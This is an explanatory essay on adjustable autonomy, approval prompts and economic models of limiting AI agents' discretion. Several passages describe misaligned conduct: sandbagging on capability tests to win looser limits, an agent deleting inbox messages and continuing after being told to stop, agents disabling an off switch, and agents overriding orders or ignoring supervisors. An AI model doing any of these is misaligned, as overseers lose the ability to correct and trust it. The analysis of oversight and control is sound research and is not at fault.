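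Friday compared strategies by their expected utility, the average value of the result after subtracting the costs. The calculation requires estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much waiting costs the team, and what a delay would cost and gain. For the strategy of asking and then deciding alone after *T* minutes, it is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × (*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + *S*(*T*) × (*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*))

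*Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, *p*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the total loss from waiting until *t*. The first part covers replies that arrive within *T* minutes, and the second covers the case where the human still hasn't replied by then, which has probability *S*(*T*).

Users took about five minutes to reply at their workstations and about an hour on a handheld device. Scerri and colleagues used these figures to calculate the following values for a small meeting in which the user plays an active part and a large one in which the user mostly listens.

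| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

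The enormous losses are not realistic estimates, because they result from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Comparing the other columns is more useful. Asking is well worth it when the user is in the office, but it has no benefit when a room full of people would have to wait an hour for a reply.

Giving the user more time to answer helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because a user who almost always replies quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever replies won't use it.

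Friday needed a plan for changing circumstances because users move around. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, to calculate the best next step in each of 2,800 situations per meeting. Friday might ask a user in her office, wait a little, and delay the meeting if she still hadn't left. It could not delay the same meeting more than three times. For choosing speakers, where circumstances hardly varied, the researchers found that three lines of code for "ask, then decide" worked about as well.

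Over seven months the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. The second version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group working without the system. The users also adapted to their agents, with some coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

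### When to stop waiting

To see how long an agent should wait for a user, suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The user replies at a random time, after 20 minutes on average, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is always about 0.05. Each further minute of waiting reduces the final value by 0.01 times the number of minutes already waited.

Waiting one more minute brings a 0.05 chance of gaining 4, an expected gain of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. After *t* minutes, waiting another minute loses 0.01 × *t*. This loss is only 0.1 after ten minutes, so the agent should keep waiting. After 20 minutes the loss equals the gain, and later it exceeds it, so the agent should take the decision back at 20 minutes.

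| Strategy | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| Decide at once | 6.0 |
| Ask and wait for 5 minutes | 6.8 |
| Ask and wait for 20 minutes | 7.5 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 6.0 |

Waiting indefinitely is no better than never asking, because the occasional very long wait cancels out the benefit of the better decision.

The answer depends on the penalty for each minute of waiting rising over time. With a constant penalty of 0.1 per minute, waiting would always be worthwhile and the agent should never take the decision back, while with a constant penalty of 0.3 it should never ask.

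It also depends on the agent judging its own ability correctly. An overconfident agent that values its decision at 9 would expect to gain only 0.05 per minute from waiting, and would take over after five minutes. Its supervisor therefore loses most of the time available to intervene.

### When nobody answers about an irreversible action

The example assumes that the agent's decision is reasonably good on average. Suppose instead that an agent plans to delete some records. Deleting them is worth 10 if nobody needs them, but there is a 5% chance that somebody does, and then the loss is 1,000. Deleting them without approval is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 on average, whereas leaving them alone is worth 0. The agent should drop the plan however long the user takes to respond.

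An agent that thought it was wrong only once in a thousand times would calculate a value of about 9 and go ahead. But its estimate of how often it is wrong is least reliable when it has misunderstood something. Doing nothing protects against a bad estimate, because a user who returns the next morning can still approve the deletion but could not undo one the agent had already made. Her silence until then is not consent, since she may not have seen the question.

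The fallback for an irreversible action should be to do nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond to a request for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that Claude Code can use to block risky actions. If the check blocks too many and there is no person to ask, the software ends the run. The rule has exceptions where inaction is dangerous, for instance when an aircraft loses contact with its supervisor.

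### Constraints that users could add

Some Electric Elves users wanted guarantees that did not depend on Friday's estimates, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions and situations. For example, a user could forbid Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, or forbid it to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether the user was coming.

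These constraints overrode expected utility, much as Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules override orders. If a user forbade action *a* in situation *s*, Friday could use only plans with zero probability of reaching *s* and then doing *a*. If a user's constraints ruled out every action in some situation, Friday also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead to that situation.

A user could use such a constraint to forbid Friday to cancel any meeting without a reply, so that the fallback is to do nothing. But the guarantee depends on Friday having accurate information. A constraint that applies when the user is in her office does not help if Friday's data places her somewhere else.

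### Agents that regulate their own obedience

In Electric Elves, a separate planning mechanism decided who had control. *A Dynamic Coordination Mechanism Using Adjustable Autonomy*, by van der Vecht, Dignum and colleagues, instead makes adjustable autonomy part of the agent's own reasoning. Before the agent chooses an action, its rules determine which of its observations and received messages will influence the choice. An agent that accepts every order has no autonomy in this sense, and one that ignores all messages is fully autonomous.

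A simulation with four firefighters and a coordinator tested the idea. Obedient firefighters went only where the coordinator sent them. Independent ones ignored the coordinator and went to fires they could see. Adjustable ones followed an order if they had one and otherwise relied on their own observations. The table shows how long each team took to put out all the fires.

| Scenario | Obedient | Independent | Adjustable |
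| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires spread evenly | 38.7 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| Coordinator sees only half the area | 66.6 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Fires spread unevenly | 69.8 | 93.8 | 70.2 |

The obedient team was slow when its coordinator missed fires, and the independent team was slow when some firefighters could not see any fires. The adjustable team came close to the better of the two every time. But adjustable firefighters could use their own judgement only when they had no order. The experiment therefore supports letting agents fill gaps in their instructions, but provides little evidence on whether to let them reject instructions.

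Van der Vecht and colleagues also want to allow the second kind of freedom. One of their example rules makes an agent ignore all messages when it believes it is in danger. This rule could save a firefighter whose coordinator cannot see a collapsing roof. But if the agent is wrong about the danger, it will ignore a message telling it to stop, and its supervisor will be unable to correct the mistake.

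An agent's freedom can change while it works without any explicit rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. A stop command should therefore bypass the agent's reasoning, for example by ending the program or withdrawing the agent's access. An agent can safely decide how much weight to give ordinary influences, such as advice from other agents, as long as it cannot filter out a stop command.

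### Five roles and a certificate

Today's language-model agents usually share control with a user in simpler ways. Feng and colleagues propose five user roles, which differ in how the user can intervene.

| User's role | What the user can do | When the agent involves the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Plan and direct all the work | The agent acts only when the user calls on it |
| Collaborator | Edit the plan, share the work, take over at any time | Frequently, as both work |
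| Consultant | Give feedback, pause the agent and ask for changes | When it needs expertise or preferences |
| Approver | Approve or reject important actions, supply passwords | Only when it cannot or may not continue alone |
| Observer | Read a log and press an emergency off-switch | Never |

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest of these levels at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that the agent never exceeds that level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent access to a database would have to renew the certificate.

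Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first testing it with no help, then gradually involving a user until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not whether it will stop for approval when it could succeed without approval. Whether it stops matters more for safety, so a certifier would also have to test that.

Certificates would help a company learn how another company's agent behaves, but they cannot certify how well the user will oversee it. An approver who accepts everything gives an agent nearly as much freedom as an observer does. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from accepting requests without scrutiny.

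Users may also find the roles hard to recognize. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested a survey on three people, who found the five roles difficult to interpret. The researchers replaced the roles with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

### How people supervise coding agents

Much of the evidence about how people respond to approval requests comes from Claude Code. Users approved 93% of its permission prompts in one count and 97% in a later one, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

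Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and secretly replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Still, the decline during a session is good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them.

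Many users stop looking at approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic suggests that people gradually come to trust the agent, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

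Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between two messages from its user), compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to move from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in, though they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Watching works for mistakes that users can reverse, but an interruption may come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

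Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than other developers. The survey cannot show why, but it suggests that warning people about the risks is not enough.

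The prompts themselves are partly to blame, because they often show a command without its consequences. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

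### Rules that lead back to the prompt

If people tire of prompts, they could set rules in advance, as the users of Electric Elves did. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

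| Method | Share of excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User's own rules | about 40% | 10.9 |

The rules did worst mainly because people put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan did not establish why, but perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them. All three groups felt similarly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected.

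Some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group let the assistant do. The percentages therefore partly reflect what people were happy to accept. They are still a reason to encourage firm "never" rules for actions that a user would always regret.

### How much protection approval gives

People stopped about 60% of excessive actions in Yan's experiment and 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, in plain language that named the recipient or the amount of money. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, often after dozens of others. This suggests that approval works better when requests are rare and easy to understand, although the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

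People also seem to judge plans better than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. A likely reason is that permission requests concern how to do the work, which users mostly leave to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes about 80% of those about how to do it.

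Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who replies always gives the right answer. If that is wrong, asking is worth much less, and if the user approves everything, asking only adds delay. Suppose the agent in the waiting example proposes a decision worth 6, and the user improves it to 10 only 14% of the time and otherwise just agrees. Her reply is then worth about 6.6 on average, and the agent should wait less than three minutes for it instead of 20.

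Anthropic has responded by asking people less often. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a transfer-of-control strategy like Friday's, but triggered by a series of blocked actions.

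Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and benefits commercially when agents work without interruption. The check also missed 11% of the commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data support that conclusion, but they give weaker support to its preferred alternative of making sure people can monitor agents and intervene, because the company did not measure how much harm interruptions prevent.

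It is better to reserve approval for plans and irreversible actions. A model estimated that about 0.8% of the nearly one million agent actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would rarely interrupt its user. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the approval prompt also state that the action is irreversible. But even the more attentive people in Yan's study let through four in ten of the actions they should have questioned, so approval should not be the only protection for a database that nobody can restore.

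## When is it worth limiting an agent's discretion?

An agent's discretion is the set of choices it may make without asking. Narrowing that set prevents some bad choices but also prevents some good ones, and checking the agent takes time and money. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models for comparing these advantages and disadvantages. Each model leaves out something important, so a designer needs more than one.

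### An agent that knows more but wants something else

Suppose a company has an agent that rents computing capacity for its website. The right amount, *θ*, changes every day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most the site could need. Only the agent can see *θ*. But its designers rewarded it mainly for keeping the site fast, so it prefers to rent *b* more than the right amount. The company's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

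The economist Bengt Holmström developed this kind of model in his 1978 thesis and a 1984 paper. The company can't pay the agent to behave differently, so it can only decide which amounts the agent may choose from. It has three obvious options:

- **Full discretion.** The agent rents *θ* + *b* every day, so the loss is always *b*².
- **A fixed rule.** The agent always rents ½, whatever the site needs. The average loss is ∫₀¹ (½ − *θ*)² d*θ* = 1/12.
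- **A cap.** The agent may rent any amount up to 1 − *b*.

Under the cap, the agent gets the amount it wants as long as *θ* is below 1 − 2*b*, and the loss on those days is *b*². On the remaining days, which make up a share 2*b* of the total, it rents exactly 1 − *b*. This is the midpoint of what the site needs on those days, so the cap works like a well-chosen fixed rule for the busiest days. The average squared error over a range of width 2*b* is (2*b*)²/12, or *b*²/3. The average loss under the cap is therefore:

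(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

If *b* is 0.2, for example, the agent rents what it likes on the quieter 60% of days and 0.8 on the other 40%.

| Agent's bias *b* | Full discretion | Fixed rule | Cap at 1 − *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.083 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

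Limited discretion beats both full discretion and a fixed rule when the bias *b* is between 0 and ½. At ½ the agent always rents as much as the cap allows, so the company might as well use a fixed rule. When the bias is very small, the cap saves almost nothing, and a company that had to pay to enforce it could reasonably do without it. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, credits Holmström with the general result that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

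A cap isn't always the best kind of limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, find that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that the answer changes if only a few situations are possible. Their example is a jury that would rather compromise than fail to reach a verdict. If the evidence for murder is unclear, the jury may convict on a lesser charge of which the defendant is certainly innocent, so judges forbid that compromise.

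The same method can work on the computing agent. Suppose the site needs either nothing or the full amount, and *b* is 0.2. An agent with a cap of 0.8 would rent 0.2 on idle days and 0.8 on busy ones, so it would be wrong every day. If the company permits only 0 and 1, the agent chooses correctly every time, because 0 is closer than 1 to the 0.2 it would otherwise rent on an idle day.

### Asking the agent, or keeping a veto

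Instead of limiting the agent, the company could ask it how much the site needs and then decide for itself. But the agent has a reason to exaggerate, and the company knows it. With *b* at 0.2, the most informative report the company can believe is whether *θ* is above or below 0.1. It would then rent 0.55 or 0.05, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent that sees a need of exactly 0.1 would like to rent 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. The company's average loss is about 0.061, more than the 0.040 it would lose by giving the agent full discretion.

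Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a principal does better by delegating the decision than by asking the agent for information, as long as the conflict between their goals isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One plausible reason is that an agent expecting a veto proposes what is likely to be approved, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

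This result is a warning for companies that have a person approve everything an agent does. But Dessein assumes that the agent is a self-interested expert and that the principal knows less than the agent, so the result may not apply to a supervisor who knows something the agent doesn't.

Formal approval may also give a supervisor less control than it seems to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is held by whoever controls the information. An AI system that selects the options managers see and describes the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority, even though the managers still approve every decision.

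### When nobody knows the agent's bias

The calculation above assumes that the company knows *b*. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic for AI systems. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, they assume the principal can only estimate an agent's values, accuracy and reach (the actions available to it).

Their main result is that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement between the agent and the principal, but handing over one kind of decision does not. In their example, the agent decides whether to bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent forecasts 60% on days when it will rain and 40% on days when it won't, so its forecasts are far too cautious. A bet costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. When *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts exactly the bets that win. At any other price, it does what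 the principal would have done. The principal should therefore let it place these bets, even though she would disagree with some of its choices if she knew its forecast. For example, rain is certain when the agent forecasts 60%, but it still turns down a bet that costs 0.9.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, bring uncertainty about the bias into Holmström's model and apply it to AI agents. They find that, as long as the possible biases aren't too large, the best limit is a single cap at:

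1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias)

If *b* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the cap should be about 0.78, slightly tighter than the 0.8 for a known bias of 0.2. The average loss is about 0.033, compared with 0.050 under full discretion. If the company knew each agent's bias and set the cap to match, the loss would be 0.031. Not knowing the bias adds little to the loss because the cap limits the damage from the more biased agent. The company can't learn the biases by offering several caps and letting agents choose, since the more biased agents would pick the loosest. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* likewise concludes that one cap for everyone is best if the principal is averse enough to large errors.

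AI companies often test a model's abilities before deciding what it may do. Bergemann and colleagues show that such tests may be useless for setting limits if more capable agents are also more biased. The company would then want tighter limits on more capable agents, so a capable agent can get looser ones by deliberately doing badly on the test (sandbagging). If more capable agents are less biased, the tests work, because a weak agent cannot fake an ability it lacks.

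The supervisor may be another AI system with its own bias. In one of their examples, a monitor prefers amounts 0.1 above the right one. The agent it supervises has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and otherwise none. The company can let the monitor approve or reject the agent's work, choose the agent's permitted range, or set its rewards. With more power, the monitor corrects more of the agent's bias but also imposes more of its own. Their formulas imply that the monitor should be limited to approving or rejecting work if the agent is biased less than about 9% of the time, and should set the rewards if the agent is biased more than about 12% of the time.

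The analysis above assumes an agent that sees the situation perfectly, makes no mistakes and always respects its cap, so it does not describe agents that escape from sandboxes. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study an AI that is either completely aligned with its principal or completely misaligned, and leave partial alignment to future work. In the rental example, the squared error is also limited, because the agent can't rent much more than the site could ever need. The model is therefore a poor guide to agents that can do unlimited damage in a single day.

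### Rare disasters

Suppose an agent saves its owner $20 per task by tidying up customer accounts, but once in 100,000 tasks it destroys data worth $5 million. Disasters cost $50 per task on average, so the owner loses $30 per task by using the agent. Suppose the owner then adds a check that costs $3 per task and stops 90% of disasters. The average cost of disasters falls to $5 per task, and the owner gains $20 − $3 − $5 = $12 per task.

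More generally, if the agent saves *s* per task, the check costs *c* and stops a share *r* of disasters, and each disaster has probability *p* and costs *L*, the value per task is:

*s* − *c* − (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*

The answer depends heavily on *p*.

| Probability of a disaster per task | Value without the check | Value with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | $19.50 | $16.95 |
| 1 in 1 million | $15.00 | $16.50 |
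| 1 in 100,000 | −$30 | $12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$480 | −$33 |

The check is worthwhile if the probability of disaster, *p*, is above about 1 in 1.5 million. If *p* is above about 1 in 29,000, the owner shouldn't use the agent for this work even with the check. The range between these thresholds is wide, so an owner can misjudge *p* severalfold and still be right to use the agent with the check.

Owners can easily be wrong by more than that. After 1,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that nothing has gone wrong, and the owner has saved $20,000. Even after 100,000 tasks, there is still a 37% chance that nothing has gone wrong. Many owners of such an agent would conclude from experience that the check isn't worth $3.

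By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent tasks have produced no disasters, one can be 95% confident that the probability of a disaster is below about 3/*n*, because a higher probability would have produced at least one disaster 95% of the time. Without the check, the agent breaks even at a disaster probability of 1 in 250,000. The owner would need 750,000 tasks without a disaster to be confident that the probability is lower than that, and 4.5 million to be confident that the check isn't worth its cost.

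Even then, the calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Knight Capital's unused trading function did no harm for nine years, until an update switched it back on. A new model, tool or kind of customer can suddenly change the probability of disaster, and the old record is then little help in estimating it. Disasters may also cluster, because copies of an agent share the same faults.

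Giving an agent discretion can change the problems it encounters. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an agent with greater reach faces different decisions from those its principal would have faced. It may, for instance, end up in high-stakes automated negotiations that no person would have entered. A principal who trusts the agent's judgement on ordinary problems could still be right not to delegate if the agent tends to get into worse ones.

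Testers can more easily measure how many disasters a check stops, because they can plant dangerous actions among harmless ones, as Anthropic did with coding agents. If a $3 check on the account-tidying agent stopped 89% of disasters, like Anthropic's automated check, the agent would be worth about $11.50 per task. If it stopped only 14%, like the human testers, the owner would still lose about $26 per task. False alarms that stopped one harmless task in five would cost the owner a further $4 per task.

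Limiting the damage from a disaster may be better than trying to prevent it. Suppose a backup costs $1 per task and reduces the loss from $5 million to $50,000, the cost of restoring the data. The agent is then worth $20 − $1 − $0.50 = $18.50 per task without any other check, and the owner no longer needs to know *p* very precisely.

These averages are for an owner who can pay for every disaster. An owner with only $300,000 to lose has an expected loss of $3 per task, because other people bear the rest. Such an owner makes $17 per task without the check and $16.70 with it, so the owner does better by skipping a check that would save everyone together $42 per task. Compulsory insurance or a legal requirement to use the check could correct this.

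The model also represents the check as stopping a fixed share of disasters. It doesn't cover when a supervisor's judgement is better than the agent's.

### Deferring to a supervisor

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether an agent would let a person switch it off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. The paper shows that an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is.

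In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a rough idea of it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The robot's options have these average values:

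- Act at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to a human who always judges correctly: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who judges perfectly, because the human permits the good actions and blocks the bad ones. They also prove that deferring is strictly better than the alternatives whenever the action might be either good or bad, even if the robot is very confident that it is good.

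Real supervisors make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 50 = 9 − 14*e*

This is more than 4 as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 0.36. If asking costs 2, the limit falls to about 0.21. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. What the car should do is clear, and the toddler is a terrible judge of it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

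The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's skill. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time, so that deferring is worth 6.2. A robot that puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1% when it is really 10% would defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time, so it acts alone and gets 4. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain of what the human wants will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. But making robots as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them.

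### What kind of mistakes do supervisors make?

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own version, the human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She permits an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* makes her a worse judge. With *β* at 10, she wrongly blocks 27% of good actions but permits less than 1% of bad ones, and deferring is worth about 6.5. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, call such assumptions typically unrealistic and work out what the robot should do for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

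People supervising coding agents tend to make the opposite mistake and approve too much. If a supervisor never blocks a good action but catches only 14% of the bad ones, deferring is worth about 4.7, barely more than acting alone. A small penalty for asking would cancel the difference.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to keep its off switch when the human isn't fully rational, and warns against building agents on models that ignore their own uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the result weakens if the human's judgement is poor or the agent is overconfident. It also repeats a limit acknowledged by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that an agent with another source of information about what people want may prefer to disable the switch and consult that source before deciding.

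A more basic problem with applying the theorem to language-model agents is that it concerns an agent built to maximize the human's utility and to reason correctly about it, which nobody can currently guarantee of a language model. Developers can instead train a model to accept correction, whether or not it would decide to do so by itself, and designers can put the off switch out of the model's reach. The arithmetic is still useful for deciding when an agent should ask, because the designer can do the calculation instead of the agent.

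### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead considers a human and an agent who each know only part of the situation. In one example, an agent has a program for deleting some files. The agent knows whether the program is an old or a new type, and the human knows whether her computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system. The four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

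| | Old type of program | New type of program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks and can't describe the program, the human should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which gives an average value of 1. The agent does better if it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, which raises the average to 1.75. It then sometimes runs a program that doesn't work, but never one that crashes the computer. Asking about everything is worse because the human's answer has to cover both types of program.

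If the agent can tell the human which type it has, she can make every decision correctly, and the value rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. This is a good argument for approval requests that explain what a command will do. However, they show that partial improvements can have odd effects. For example, giving the human somewhat more information can make it best for the agent to defer less often. Their model includes no penalty for taking up the human's attention, which favours asking.

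Two newer models include a penalty for using the human's attention. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The agent can learn to act alone when it is safe and ask when the risk is high. This is closer to how developers train agents today, since the agent learns to defer through rewards. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) objects that *The Oversight Game* gives both sides full information. In its own version, the human knows her preferences, the agent knows how good its proposals are, and neither can see what the other knows.

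Local knowledge also explains why Dessein's result about vetoes doesn't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game. In Dessein's model, the principal knows less than the agent and wants something different, so a veto adds little knowledge and gives the agent a reason to distort its proposals. In the off-switch game, the human knows more than the robot, which has no wish to mislead her. A veto is most useful when the supervisor has information that the agent lacks.

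### Should an agent ever disobey?

A supervisor can also give bad orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants and then does what seems best for her. They define the autonomy advantage, Δ, as the average extra reward from the robot's own choice compared with the order:

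Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

An obedient robot has a Δ of zero by definition, because Δ measures how much better a robot does than one that always follows orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that correctly infers a person's preferences from her orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. If she has ordered the quietest hotel on nine trips and a room above a nightclub on the tenth, she has probably made a mistake, and the robot would probably serve her better by booking a quiet hotel again.

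The result can reverse if the robot's model of human preferences leaves out things people care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with such models disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. A booking agent that considers only noise and price might treat a request for a more expensive hotel as an error, when the traveller uses a wheelchair and the cheaper hotel has no lift. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than purely obedient ones.

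Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test its own model. The robot obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees with them, and checks whether any preferences would make each order the best choice. A robot with a complete model nearly always finds some. If the robot often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test removed much of the harm from missing features and did no harm when the model was complete.

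They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. This conclusion is reasonable, though the evidence consists of proofs and simulations that model human error with a simple formula. It also applies only to ordinary orders, since an agent should never be able to overrule a stop command.

### What a designer needs to estimate

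The rare-disaster model and the off-switch game lead to the same condition for checking an agent's actions. Let *q* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *G* the gain if it isn't. The supervisor misses a share *m* of harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share *f* of good ones, and each check costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile if:

*q* × *L* × (1 − *m*) > (1 − *q*) × *G* × *f* + *c*

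The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is what it costs. Five variables determine the result.

| Variable | Effect on the case for a limit | How to estimate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict of goals | A larger conflict makes harmful actions more likely (*q*) | Compare the agent's choices with those the principal would make with the same information |
| Local knowledge | An agent that sees what the supervisor can't makes the supervisor's errors more likely (*m* and *f*) | Give supervisors cases with and without the agent's information |
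| Reversibility | An action that someone can undo causes a smaller loss (*L*) | Practise restoring the data, and measure the time and cost |
| Supervisor's error rate | Errors reduce the harm prevented (*m*) and block good actions (*f*) | Plant known good and bad actions among real ones |
| Cost of checking | A higher cost (*c*) makes checking worthwhile only for larger losses | Count the supervisor's time and the delay to other people |

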